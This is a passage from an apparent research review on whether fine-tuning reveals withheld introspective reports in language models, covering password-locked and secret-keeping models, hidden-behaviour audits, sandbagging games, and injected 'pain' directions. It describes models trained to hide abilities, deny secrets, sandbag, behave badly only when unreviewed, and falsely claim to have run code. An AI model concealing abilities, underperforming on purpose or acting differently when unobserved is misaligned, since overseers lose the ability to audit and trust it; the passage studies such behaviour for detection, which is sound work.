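Binder and colleagues tested whether the examples alone could explain such gains by training a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because in a separate test GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

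This is a strong control for what a model could learn from the training data alone. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model's advantage in predicting itself may come from inherent differences between the two models. Binder and colleagues partly answer this with a second experiment, in which they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

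The untrained models answered the questions and got them wrong, so they were not withholding reports, even if the trained models have privileged access. Binder and colleagues suggest that a trained model works out the answer it would give and then extracts its second character. An untrained model can do each step separately, so the training may have taught it to combine them. Singh and colleagues point out that this requires privileged access but does not require the model to represent its own representations.

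The failures fit this explanation. The trained models could not predict the main character of a story they would write, probably because a whole story is too long to work out before the first word of the answer. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change an answer when the user challenged it. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

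Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, come closer to what the unlocking argument requires, because they used far fewer examples. They took the version of GPT-4o that had learned to choose for 100 imaginary people, trained it on 50 correct reports of the weights, one each for half of these people, and tested it on the other half. The correlation between its reports and the weights behind its choices rose from 0.54 to 0.74, and from 0.50 to 0.75 in the smaller GPT-4o mini.

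The weights for different people were random and unrelated, so the 50 reports contained no information about the people in the test. The training must have improved how the models used information they had already stored. It also improved their reports of preferences that came from their original training rather than the experiment, which suggests that the improvement was fairly general.

These results are better evidence that the models had the information than that they were withholding it. The models already gave partly right numbers before the extra training, and the examples may have taught them a better way to turn a tendency into a number between −100 and 100. Singh and colleagues observe that the experiment concerns stable traits, not the computation behind a single answer. A model might learn to report such a trait well and still be unable to report a thought injected a moment ago.

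Reports can even become accurate without any training on reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B only on choices of this kind and tested it as it learned:

| | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of its choices with the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of its reports with the weights behind its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

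The early and late versions seem to differ in where the adapter stored the preferences. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from successive layers, the late version responded five or six layers earlier than the early one. They suggest that reports become accurate once the preferences are stored early enough in the network for its existing machinery to put them into words. Someone who had added a few example reports between the two versions could easily have concluded that the examples unlocked an ability.

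A test on the smaller Qwen3-14B supports this. The model did not learn to report accurately when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training can therefore make a state reportable by moving it, without removing a habit of denial or teaching the model how to report. To detect this, researchers can give a comparison model the same amount of extra training on data that contains no reports.

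### Accurate reports that ignore the state

A trained model's reports may also be accurate without depending on the state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* trained Llama-3.2-1B to report how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. After ordinary fine-tuning, its reports on new text were accurate. But when the researchers changed the neuron's value while the model was running, reports on late-layer neurons did not follow the new value, except at the last words before the question. The model had apparently learned to estimate the neuron's activity from the context.

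Including replaced values in the training largely solved this problem, but the skill did not extend to neurons or layers missing from the training data. In another variant, the researchers switched the adapter off while the model read the text, so that the original network produced the state, and turned it on only for the question. Reports on ordinary text stayed about as accurate, but when the researchers replaced values, the reports did not follow the new ones, even in the early layers. This suggests that the original model could not have reported these neurons' values from the state itself, and that training had to change how the network carried the information.

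### Controls that separate unlocking from teaching

No single control settles the question, but together they can make one explanation much more likely:

| Control | Result that favours unlocking | Result that favours teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Test after 10, 100, 1,000 and more examples | Reports improve at once and level off | Reports improve gradually with more labels |
| Train on an arbitrary rule that is equally easy for a probe | The model learns the real report much faster | The model learns both at about the same rate |
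| Give a base model the same training | The chat model needs far fewer examples | Both need about the same number |
| Test other kinds of state | Reports of other states improve too | Only states like those in training improve |
| Train only on willingness to report | Correct reports rise more than false ones | Correct and false reports rise together |
| Measure sensitivity before and after | d′ stays the same, or jumps after very few examples | d′ grows with the number of labels |

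The arbitrary rule adapts a method from research on probes. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks*, in which a probe learns labels assigned to words at random. A probe that does as well on these as on the real labels may succeed because of its own capacity to learn. For a fine-tune, researchers could pick a random direction and train the model to answer "Yes" when an injected vector points along it and "No" when it points the other way. If the model learns this report, which it could not have been withholding, as quickly as it learns to report injected thoughts, then quick learning is not evidence that the fine-tune unlocked a withheld report.

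Fine-tuning on the real task with shuffled yes and no labels teaches the model that "Yes" is an acceptable answer without teaching it when to say so. If hits soon rise well above false positives, the model must already have had some evidence about the injection. Only the early results are useful, because continued training on random labels rewards the model for ignoring that evidence.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, base Gemma3-27B could not tell injected trials from controls. Training it on 5,000 ordinary preference pairs, without any injections, raised the difference between its detection and false positive rates from −2.7 to at most +4.6 percentage points. The difference was +38.2 points for the released chat model, so this brief general training did not reproduce the effect of full post-training.

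Training the same bias vector on the base and chat versions would be a more direct test. If the vector worked equally well on both, its success on the chat model would not be evidence that post-training suppressed a report. If it worked only on the chat model, post-training probably created something that the vector unlocks. A chat model may also learn any question-and-answer task faster than a base model, so both versions should be trained on the arbitrary rule too.

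Held-out words are a weak test of whether a skill is general, because researchers make the vectors for those words by the same method as the training vectors. Vectors made by a different method are a better test, and a different kind of state is better still. The transfer failures in *Steering Awareness*, with the bias vector, and in a model Ferrara trained to report injected pain all favour teaching over unlocking. But they don't rule out unlocking, because a habit of denial can also be narrow. Fine-tuning could unlock reports of injected thoughts without affecting how a model judges who wrote a passage.

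Training a model only to be willing to report its internal states is the cleanest control, because it provides no labels from which the model could learn detection. The best existing example is the preference training that rewarded models for affirming internal states, which increased correct reports with few false ones. If such training did not increase correct reports, the result would be less informative, since the training might have targeted the wrong habit.

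### An invented learning curve

The following invented numbers show how two models could reach the same result in different ways. Model A has a high threshold for reporting, which training lowers. Model B starts with no usable information about the injection and learns a new skill.

| Labelled examples | A: hits | A: false positives | A: d′ | B: hits | B: false positives | B: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
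| 0 | 20% | 0.03% | 2.56 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 10 | 70% | 2% | 2.56 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 42% | 31% | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 75% | 18% | 1.59 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |

The two models are indistinguishable after 10,000 examples and differ most clearly after ten. At that point, A reports more of what it could already detect, while B only answers yes more often. If a model had instead been turning correct yes answers into no, its d′ would start low and might jump to 2.56 within the first ten examples.

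A jump that early would still need a comparison, since a very easy skill may also take only a few examples to learn. If the same model, with the same training settings, needed 1,000 examples to learn an arbitrary rule that is equally easy for a probe, new learning would be an unlikely explanation for a jump after ten. Researchers can also measure how quickly real withholding disappears by using password-locked models, which they train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

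## Checking the tests on models trained to withhold

Researchers can learn how quickly a withheld report returns during training, or how often refusal ablation brings one back, only by running each test on models whose condition they already know. They need some models that have the information and are trained not to give it, and others that never had it. The first group gives the test's hit rate, and the second gives its false positive rate.

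### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced a way to build a model with a hidden ability. They trained it to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model when it did not. For programming problems, a model with seven billion parameters learned to imitate the poor solutions of a one-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password. Researchers can use the password to confirm that the model still has the ability, because a model that had become worse at programming would fail even with the password.

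Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programs, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a whole solution. Training on problems from one subject usually restored performance on others as well, even when each subject had its own password.

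Training on answers from a weaker model left performance below the level that the password unlocked, however many answers were used. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but the locked model must sometimes produce a good answer for the training to reward. It recovered most of the programming ability but much less of the mathematical ability, where the locked model was imitating a very bad model. When the locked model produced random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. A model that denies every injected thought would cause the same problem, because it never gives a correct report to reward. If it still denied them after such training, that would be weak evidence that it cannot report them.

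How researchers train a model to withhold also affects which tests work. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues used a different training method to make hidden abilities harder to recover. Prompting still recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but steering did not. On programming problems, only fine-tuning worked.

### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. This is closer to a suppressed report than the behavior of a password-locked model, which performs badly but does not deny anything. One model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another followed an instruction in its prompt written in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters, but would not reveal the instruction.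 A third gave advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender.

A smaller language model, acting as auditor, then tried to guess each secret. The most effective methods needed no access to activations. Cywiński and colleagues began the trained model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue, or had it write the user's next message instead of its own. With these methods, the auditor correctly guessed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, although random guessing would get the gender right half the time. The methods largely failed on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for the word in another language worked better, so the trained model still had the information.

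Tools that read the activations, including the logit lens, also helped the auditor, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so the secret may not be active while the model denies knowing it. If a probe finds nothing during a denial, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Concept injection largely avoids this problem because the researcher adds the state to the activations directly.

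As a control, Cywiński and colleagues applied the same activation tools to the original models, which had not been trained to keep secrets. The tools helped the auditor only with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. An earlier draft of the study had overestimated the tools because the training sets for the secret word and the user's gender were small and contained nothing else, which biased the activations towards the secret. Adding ten times as much unrelated chat corrected this. Any test calibrated on specially trained models could similarly detect traces of the training and miss withholding that arose in some other way.

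### Error rates on models with nothing hidden

Some large studies measure only how often a test detects hidden behaviours that are present. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, and not to confess it. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its runs using ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. With that tool, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and learned to deny it by supervised fine-tuning. The tool barely helped on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and whose later training also penalised confessions. Since every model had a hidden behaviour, these figures do not show how often the investigator would report one that was not there.

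In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) showed an AI auditor 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model with no implanted behaviour and asked whether the model was hiding one. The auditor correctly concluded that nothing was hidden only 8% of the time when the prompt forbade the model to deny having goals, compared with 49% and 53% for two less forceful prompts. Under the forceful prompt, the model typically made up a goal, such as maximising user engagement. A prompt that forbids a model to deny internal states could likewise lead it to invent them.

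In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blinded test. One team prepared two models that deliberately underperformed and three that did not, and a second team of testers had to tell them apart. The table shows the probability the testers assigned to each model being an underperformer, before and after they were allowed to train the models. An answer counted as correct if this probability was at least 90% for an underperformer or at most 50% for any other model.

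| Model | Underperforms? | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The testers got one model right without training and two with it. Before training, they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. They were almost certain about Yew, which was a copy of a small benign model they already had for comparison, padded with layers that did nothing. The scoring rule probably led them to exaggerate their confidence. They also ran out of time to train Yew, or to train Oak on the tasks where it underperformed. Five models are far too few to estimate an error rate.

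Fine-tuning on one demonstration was still the testers' best method. It fully restored Cedar's performance, and a later analysis found that it would have done the same for Oak. But it also raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 percentage points. Oak's result is a bigger problem for the argument from small fine-tunes. One demonstration raised its score on computer security puzzles by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain was not performance that the lock had suppressed. The demonstration had either taught Oak something or brought out an ability that the password did not.

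The testers also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither underperforming model did better, although similar training had improved such models' performance in earlier studies. Refusal ablation could fail in the same way.

### Matched pairs

The models in that game differed in size, origin and typical behavior, and any of these differences could mislead a tester. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, instead built five pairs from the same eight-billion-parameter model. In each pair, one model behaved badly, for example by leaving out an obvious risk, but only when its prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer. The other always behaved well.

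Kane and colleagues first tried ten prompting attacks. Five began the model's answer for it, and five had it play a character other than an assistant. The two models in each pair produced the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates. Prefilling the start of the answer had worked very well on the secret-keeping models, where a correct answer contained a specific fact. But a model with no hidden tendency to leave out risks can still leave one out when its answer is prefilled. A test that has the model name an injected concept after a prefilled "yes" has the same weakness.

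They then fine-tuned both members on examples of the bad behaviour but updated only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. Updating all of them taught the behaviour to both models, and updating very few taught it to neither. At fractions in between, the model that already had the behaviour learned to show it more widely, while its partner lagged behind. Updating 5% of the parameters separated the two models in all five pairs. The best fraction was usually 3% to 10%, but for one behaviour it was 10% to 50%, so a tester who tried only one fraction could miss a difference.

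The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had implanted for the test. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, but an ordinary set of prompts does not reveal this. Updating 5% of the parameters produced 64% as much of this behaviour as updating all of them. The figure was 0% for lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in Qwen.

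These results support the idea that a model relearns what it already has faster than it learns something new. But the pairs were not perfectly matched, because the models with hidden behaviours had trained on about twice as many examples as their partners. Kane and colleagues also say they have not established the method's false positive or false negative rates.

### How much a positive result is worth

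Bayes' rule shows why both error rates matter. Let *W* mean that a model is withholding a report, and let + mean that a test succeeds in producing correct reports. Then

P(*W* | +) = P(+ | *W*) P(*W*) / [P(+ | *W*) P(*W*) + P(+ | not *W*) P(not *W*)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fine-tune restores reports in 90% of models that withhold them and produces reports in 60% of models that cannot report and must learn how. With 100 models of each kind, the fine-tune succeeds in 90 withholding models and 60 others, so a success raises the probability of withholding from 50% to only 60% (90/150). A failure is more informative in this example. It occurs in 10 withholding models and 40 others, so it lowers the probability to 20% (10/50).

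The next table also starts from even odds and shows how the value of a result changes with the error rates:

| Success in withholding models | Success in other models | Probability of withholding after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 100% | 60% | 62.5% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

Getting the fine-tune to succeed on every withholding model would make a success only slightly stronger evidence of withholding, while reducing its success rate on other models from 60% to 10% would make it much stronger evidence. The same calculation applies to the auditor that Prasanna and colleagues tested with the forceful prompt. Even if the auditor gave a positive verdict on every model with a hidden behaviour, that verdict would raise a 50% probability of a hidden behaviour only to 52%.

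Passing two tests is better evidence than passing one, but perhaps not by much. If each test had the error rates in the first row and their errors were independent, two successes would raise the probability to 69%. The second success would add less if a model could pass both tests because it learns unusually quickly.

To estimate a false positive rate, researchers need many models as well as many trials. A test that made no errors on three benign models could still be wrong about as many as 63% of such models, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 10% would take 29 models without an error. Running thousands more trials on the same three models would not help, because other models may respond to the test differently.

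### What carries over to reports of internal states

The argument from password-locked models is strong because the hidden skills are hard to learn. One example cannot teach a model to program, so when one example restores most of that ability, the model must already have had it. Detecting an injected vector can be much easier to learn, so quick recovery of that ability is weaker evidence of withholding.

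The hidden information also differs in how long it lasts. A secret word or a programming skill is stored in the weights, so an auditor can ask about it again the next day. An injected thought exists only during one trial, and the auditor may miss it by asking too late or by distracting the model with the question. A method's success at extracting stored secrets is therefore not evidence that it can extract a report of a current activation.

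It is also unclear whether brief training produces the same kind of withholding as a norm that a model learns throughout post-training. Greenblatt and colleagues examined this with very small models trained to apply simple functions to numbers. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards by fine-tuning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in larger models, even fine-tuning on unrelated data can undo withholding that researchers have trained into them.

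A test's hit rate is therefore probably higher on such models than on ordinary chat models. If the fine-tune in the example above restored reports in only 60% of models with a deeply trained norm, neither a success nor a failure would be evidence of anything. Models whose concealment occurs naturally would make a more realistic trial, as *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes for politically censored models, but they also withhold facts rather than internal states.

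### The missing experiment

No study appears to have taken a model that demonstrably reports injected states, trained it to deny them, and compared it with one that never could report them. Part of the work is done, because researchers can already train models to report injections reliably. The rest of the experiment could run as follows:

1. Train a chat model to report injected vectors, and confirm on new concepts that it has many hits and few false positives.
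2. Train it to deny every injection unless the prompt contains a password. Confirm that the password brings back its reports with the same d′.
3. Train a partner from the same chat model with the same number of examples, the same password and the same denials, but shuffle the yes and no labels in its reporting examples. Confirm that its d′ is near zero even with the password.
4. Make many such pairs from different chat models, and give them to testers who know neither the passwords nor which model is which.

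The password check in the second step is essential because training a model to deny something may also destroy the model's access to it. Prasanna and colleagues ran into this problem with some of the AuditBench models. Under the most forceful prompt, models penalised for confessing during training confessed 0.3% of the time, compared with 22% for models trained only on examples of denial. A tool that translates activations into words named the hidden behaviour in 5–6% of cases in the penalised models and 32–41% in the others. Prasanna and colleagues think the penalised models more likely lost access to the behaviour than got better at hiding it, but note that confession rates alone cannot distinguish the two.

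Making the partner is harder because an ordinary chat model that denies injections might already be withholding reports, which is what the experiment is meant to test. Researchers could avoid this by choosing a report that no ordinary training could have taught, such as one that follows an arbitrary rule about the injected vector's direction. The partner should also act on the injected state without being able to report it, as Ferrara's model may do with pain. Otherwise, a test could tell the two models apart just by detecting whether the state affects them at all.

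The testers would run every method (refusal ablation, new prompts, rewards for accuracy, brief fine-tunes and forced choices) on both models in each pair. They would decide in advance what counts as evidence of withholding, and report how often each method flagged the withholding models and how often it flagged their partners. This need not take much compute. Kane and colleagues used about 541 GPU-hours for all their experiments, including those on models with around 30 billion parameters.

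Researchers should also vary the amount of denial training, from a few hundred examples to a full stage of preference optimisation. If a method's hit rate falls as denial training gets longer, its results on briefly trained models will overstate how well it detects withholding in an ordinary chat model.

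## An injected pain state that models act on but do not report

In a November 2026 study, Ferrara applied most of the tests covered so far to an injected state that he calls pain. His models may act on this state without being able to report it.

"Pain" here names a direction in a model's activations. It does not mean that the model feels anything.

### The pain direction

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, extracted the direction from 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and control sentences that shared one feature with pain, such as fear, anger or a bodily sensation. Each sentence ended with "I feel:", and they recorded the residual stream at the colon. To get the direction, they subtracted the average recording for the controls from the average for the pain sentences, then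 removed the components along which the controls vary most. In every model, the direction separated new pain sentences from controls with an AUROC of at least 0.91.

They then tested whether adding the pain direction to Qwen2.5 chat models changed their choices. The 32-billion-parameter version had answered all eight questions about its own state with a stock denial, so they first trained an adapter on 1,684 examples to remove these denials. The steered model then had to press one of two buttons, one that deleted the user's poems and photographs of their children and one that turned on a desk lamp. It chose deletion 83% of the time with the pain direction, 10% with a sadness direction and never without steering.

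The choices do not look like attempts to escape pain. The model chose to delete the photographs 75% of the time when the alternative was a disconnected switch, but only 55% of the time when it was told the button would also relieve its pain. Tagliabue and colleagues also asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse. On 52% of prompts, the steered model named the harmful button as both the better and the worse choice, so the direction may make the model more likely to name whichever option describes harm. Results were different for a direction that represents negative states in general. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) gave a model tools to change its own steering, and it removed negative steering much more often than positive or random steering.

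### Five configurations and three conditions

Ferrara tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. He ran each Qwen model with and without the adapter that removes denials, for five configurations in total. In each trial, the model read a neutral task and wrote an answer while he added a vector at every token. In a new turn, he asked whether anything had changed and offered five options in shuffled order: pain, sadness, fear, an unusual push with no emotional character, or nothing.

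| Condition | What the model has when it reports |
|---|---|
| State | Its altered answer, with the vector re-applied to the tokens of the task and the answer |
| Text only | The same altered answer, without the vector |
| No injection | An ordinary answer, without the vector |

The difference between the first two conditions measures what the state contributes beyond the model's own words. He used 120 tasks, three wordings of the question and four strengths, and collected 88,200 reports in total. A strength of 0.6 means that the added vector is 0.6 times as long as a typical activation at that layer, which is close to the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used.

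The other vectors were a sadness vector, a fear vector and three random vectors. Ferrara rescaled the random vectors so that they shifted the model's next-token probabilities about as much as the pain vector did. He measured the shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and brought the random vectors' average divergence within 3% of the pain vector's.

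His earlier study, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, shows why random controls matter. Several models claimed that something had changed more often after a random perturbation than after the intervention under test. Microsoft's Phi-4 did so 58% of the time after a random perturbation and 29.5% of the time after the intervention. A model can evidently react to a disturbance without recognising what caused it.

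### Almost no reports of pain

In 35 of the 36 combinations of the three smaller configurations, three wordings and four strengths, no model named the injected pain. In the remaining combination, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials with the injected state and in 3 of 120 with the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials with the pain vector, and without the adapter it answered in all 17,640 of its reports that nothing had changed.

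At the highest injection strength, and with wording modelled on Lindsey's, Llama reported a change in 8 trials where the text alone produced no such report, and the reverse never happened. It did not call the change pain in any of those trials, so at most it had detected that something was unusual.

In this protocol, the vector is off while the model writes its report. After comments from Tagliabue on the first version of the study, Ferrara also ran a test with the vector left on through the question and the answer. At strength 0.6, the adapted Qwen2.5-7B named pain in 1.9% of reports, and the other four configurations never did.

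At strength 1.5, the models often stopped following the answer format and wrote lines such as "I am so damned worthless, alone", so a second model judged which state such replies described. Llama's replies now counted as pain 37.8% of the time, but the same steered Llama also found pain 38.3% of the time when it judged the tone of a neutral passage by someone else. The vector was affecting every judgement about emotion, so the 37.8% is not good evidence that Llama was reporting its own state. Only the adapted Qwen2.5-7B named pain significantly more often for itself than for the passage, by 2.2 percentage points.

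This control also helps interpret a reply from Tagliabue and colleagues' steered Llama, which described its state as "a crushing, oppressive force that threatens to consume me". The vector could have produced those words directly, as it did when Llama judged the neutral passage.

### A readable state that changes choices

The state was still present when the models answered. A probe at the last token before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy in every configuration, compared with 58% to 77% from the text alone. In Llama, a probe on the last layer could still identify, with 99.5% accuracy, which of seven conditions applied. Probe accuracy does not show that a model uses the information.

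The button task shows that the direction affects the model. The table gives the share of trials in which Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in Ferrara's version, where neither button was described as bringing relief.

| Injected direction | Instead of a lamp, no adapter | Instead of a lamp, with adapter | Instead of a disconnected switch, no adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pain | 80.2% | 83.4% | 56.2% |
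| Sadness | 29.2% | 15.8% | 55.9% |
| Fear | 3.2% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Random | 22.5% | 7.7% | 18.8% |

The effect is specific to pain only when the alternative is a harmless action. When the alternative is a switch that does nothing, sadness produces the effect just as well. Part of the effect may also come from a tendency to choose the first option. In a related task without the adapter, where one button promised relief but deleted the user's files, the pain-steered model pressed that button 67.3% of the time when the prompt described it first and 9.4% when it came second. The comparisons in the table used both orders equally, so this tendency cannot explain the gap between pain and sadness with the lamp.

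Ferrara also asked for reports after the choices that involved relief. Qwen2.5-32B without the adapter pressed a harmful button in 373 trials under the pain direction but did not name pain after any of them. A state that affects only behaviour would produce this result. Suppression could also produce it, because a rule against reporting a state need not stop the state from affecting choices.

### Training the models to report it

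A model might fail a self-report test because the question is too confusing or the scoring is too strict to count a correct report. Ferrara checked this by training an adapter to report the injected condition. In every training trial, he replaced the model's answer with the one it had written without steering, so the text was identical in all conditions and only the internal state could reveal the right label.

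After training on 80 tasks, the models reported the condition correctly on all 40 held-out tasks, and they did almost as well with a wording they had not seen in training. Without this training, the same models never named pain, sadness or fear. The trained models' success shows that the scoring can detect a correct report and that the models have enough information to give one. But brief fine-tuning can teach a new skill, so success on held-out tasks does not show that the models could have reported the state before training.

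Held-out *states* are a harder test. Ferrara trained Llama and Qwen2.5-7B on pain, fear, joy, the ocean, bread and one random direction, then injected five others. Both models still identified the trained directions every time. With the training wording, Llama named none of the new ones, and Qwen named each in at most 6% of trials. Their typical answers were:

| New direction | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
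|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Pain (100%) | Pain (80%) |
| Anger | Fear (70%) | Nothing (51%) or fear (49%) |
| Calm | Nothing | Nothing |
| Music | Joy | Nothing |
| Random | Nothing | Nothing |

The sadness vector was closer to the pain vector than to any other trained direction, and the anger vector was closest to the fear vector. The adapter seems to have learned which regions of activation space go with which labels. If training had uncovered a general ability to put states into words, we would expect the model to name sadness at least some of the time.

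The trained model in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* detected unfamiliar directions, but it had an easier task. It only had to report whether anything had changed, and the intervention always affected the first three tokens. It also learned from 400 random directions. Six directions may be too few to teach a general skill of naming, so the failure on new states could partly reflect the small training set.

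### Removing the denial of feelings

If a habit of denying feelings had stopped the model from reporting the state, the adapter that removes the habit should have let the model report it. With the wording modelled on Lindsey's, the adapted Qwen2.5-7B stopped answering "nothing" and chose "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials. The unadapted model never chose that answer. The adapted model chose it just as often without an injection, so the adapter had replaced one default answer with another, and the new answer carried almost no information about the state.

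The larger Qwen model behaved similarly. With the adapter, it gave the non-emotional answer in 71% of trials without an injection and still never named pain. But after a random vector was injected at the higher strengths, it chose the non-emotional answer 7 to 13 percentage points more often than the text alone could explain. The adapter may therefore have let the model report that something was unusual, as long as it was not an emotion.

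Ferrara also compared the pain direction with a refusal direction, which he made from 20 mild requests that assistants commonly decline and 20 similar requests that they accept. The cosine similarity between the two directions never exceeded 0.05 in Llama or 0.10 in Qwen2.5-7B from the injection layer onwards, so injecting pain does not amount to switching on refusal.

However, this is weak evidence about whether refusal blocks reports of pain, because a mechanism that blocks a report need not point in the same direction as the state being reported. In Gemma3-27B, removing refusal raised detection sharply, although the refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the one separating detected from missed concepts. Ferrara also did not check that his refusal direction controls refusal, and he did not ablate it.

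### The case for missing access

The simplest interpretation is that these models have no working connection between the pain state and their self-reports. Changing the wording of the question, the injection strength or the time of asking did not produce reports of pain, and neither did removing the trained denial. The connection appeared only after training on labelled examples, and then it worked mainly for the states in those examples.

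Ferrara also took a transcript without an injection and added the pain direction only at the last token before the answer, where the answer forms. He tried this at seven layers. "Pain" was the top answer in at most 5 of 60 trials in Llama and 1 of 60 in Qwen2.5-7B, no more than chance with eleven options. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding one vector at one token does not recreate the activations that build up when the vector is present throughout the task.

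The null result for eight models in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* makes it more plausible that models lack access to the injected pain state, because those interventions had nothing to do with pain. Reluctance to say yes might explain why Qwen2.5-7B always said that nothing had changed, but it cannot explain the failure of Mistral 7B, which said that something had changed in 94.9% of readable answers after an intervention and in 89.5% without one.

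Still, Qwen was less confident in its "no" on altered trials, averaging 0.62 instead of 0.86. A comparable test for pain would check whether confidence falls more after injecting the pain vector than after injecting a random vector that disturbs the model equally.

### The case for suppression

Pain seems to be harder for these models to report than some other states. Ferrara compared the probability of each of eleven possible answers with and without the injected state. If the injection had no specific effect, the correct label would gain the most probability in about 9% of tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B at the highest strength, the correct labels for joy, calm, the ocean and music gained the most in 15% to 55% of tasks. Pain and sadness did not meet his criteria for a specific effect at any strength. Perhaps Qwen can put internal states into words, but training has blocked it from doing so for unpleasant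 ones.

But the vectors also differ in how directly they promote their own names. An ocean vector makes a model write about the ocean, so concept leakage could explain why its label gains. The pain vector mostly brings out words other than "pain". In Ferrara's writing test, it made Llama produce words such as "guilty", "ashamed" and "stupid", but none for physical pain. Tagliabue and colleagues likewise found "pain" or "hurt" in only 9.9% of the texts that steered chat models wrote. A model might have access to the state but not consider "pain" the right name for it. That would not explain why the models usually said that nothing had changed.

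Avoidance would be more direct evidence of suppression. When Ferrara removed the option of answering "nothing" and made the models choose between two labels, re-applying the state moved 20 of 162 comparisons significantly away from the injected label and only 6 towards it. This looks like avoidance, but we need both states in a pair to rule out a preference for one label:

| Model and strength | Injected state | Other option | Correct from text alone | Correct with the state |
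|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Qwen2.5-7B, 1.5 | Pain | Fear | 59.2% | 45.8% |
| Adapted Qwen2.5-7B, 1.5 | Fear | Pain | 81.7% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0.9 | Anger | Fear | 28.3% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0.9 | Fear | Anger | 68.3% | 75.0% |

The adapted Qwen model's average accuracy fell from about 70% to 55%, but not below chance. The state apparently made the model worse at using the clues in its own text. Llama's average stayed at 48% because the state only made it choose "fear" more often, whichever vector was present. Neither pattern requires a model to recognise the right answer and avoid it.

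Re-applying the state also reduced reports after the button task. Qwen2.5-7B named pain after 15.2% of its harmful choices when it had only the transcript, and after 5.8% when it had the state as well. With the adapter, the rates were 57.4% and 35.8%. We would expect such a drop if the state triggers a rule against reporting it.

The drop in pain reports may have another explanation. The button descriptions in the transcript mentioned "your pain", so a model could name pain just by repeating the prompt, and the vector may have interfered with its reading of the prompt without triggering any rule about pain. Injected sadness and fear also reduced reports of pain after harmful choices in the unadapted model, which fits general interference better than a rule specific to pain. The drop came mainly from one button. After deleting the user's files, the model named pain in 3.1% of reports with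 the injected pain state and 21.6% without it. After deleting the photographs, the rates were 9.5% and 6.8%.

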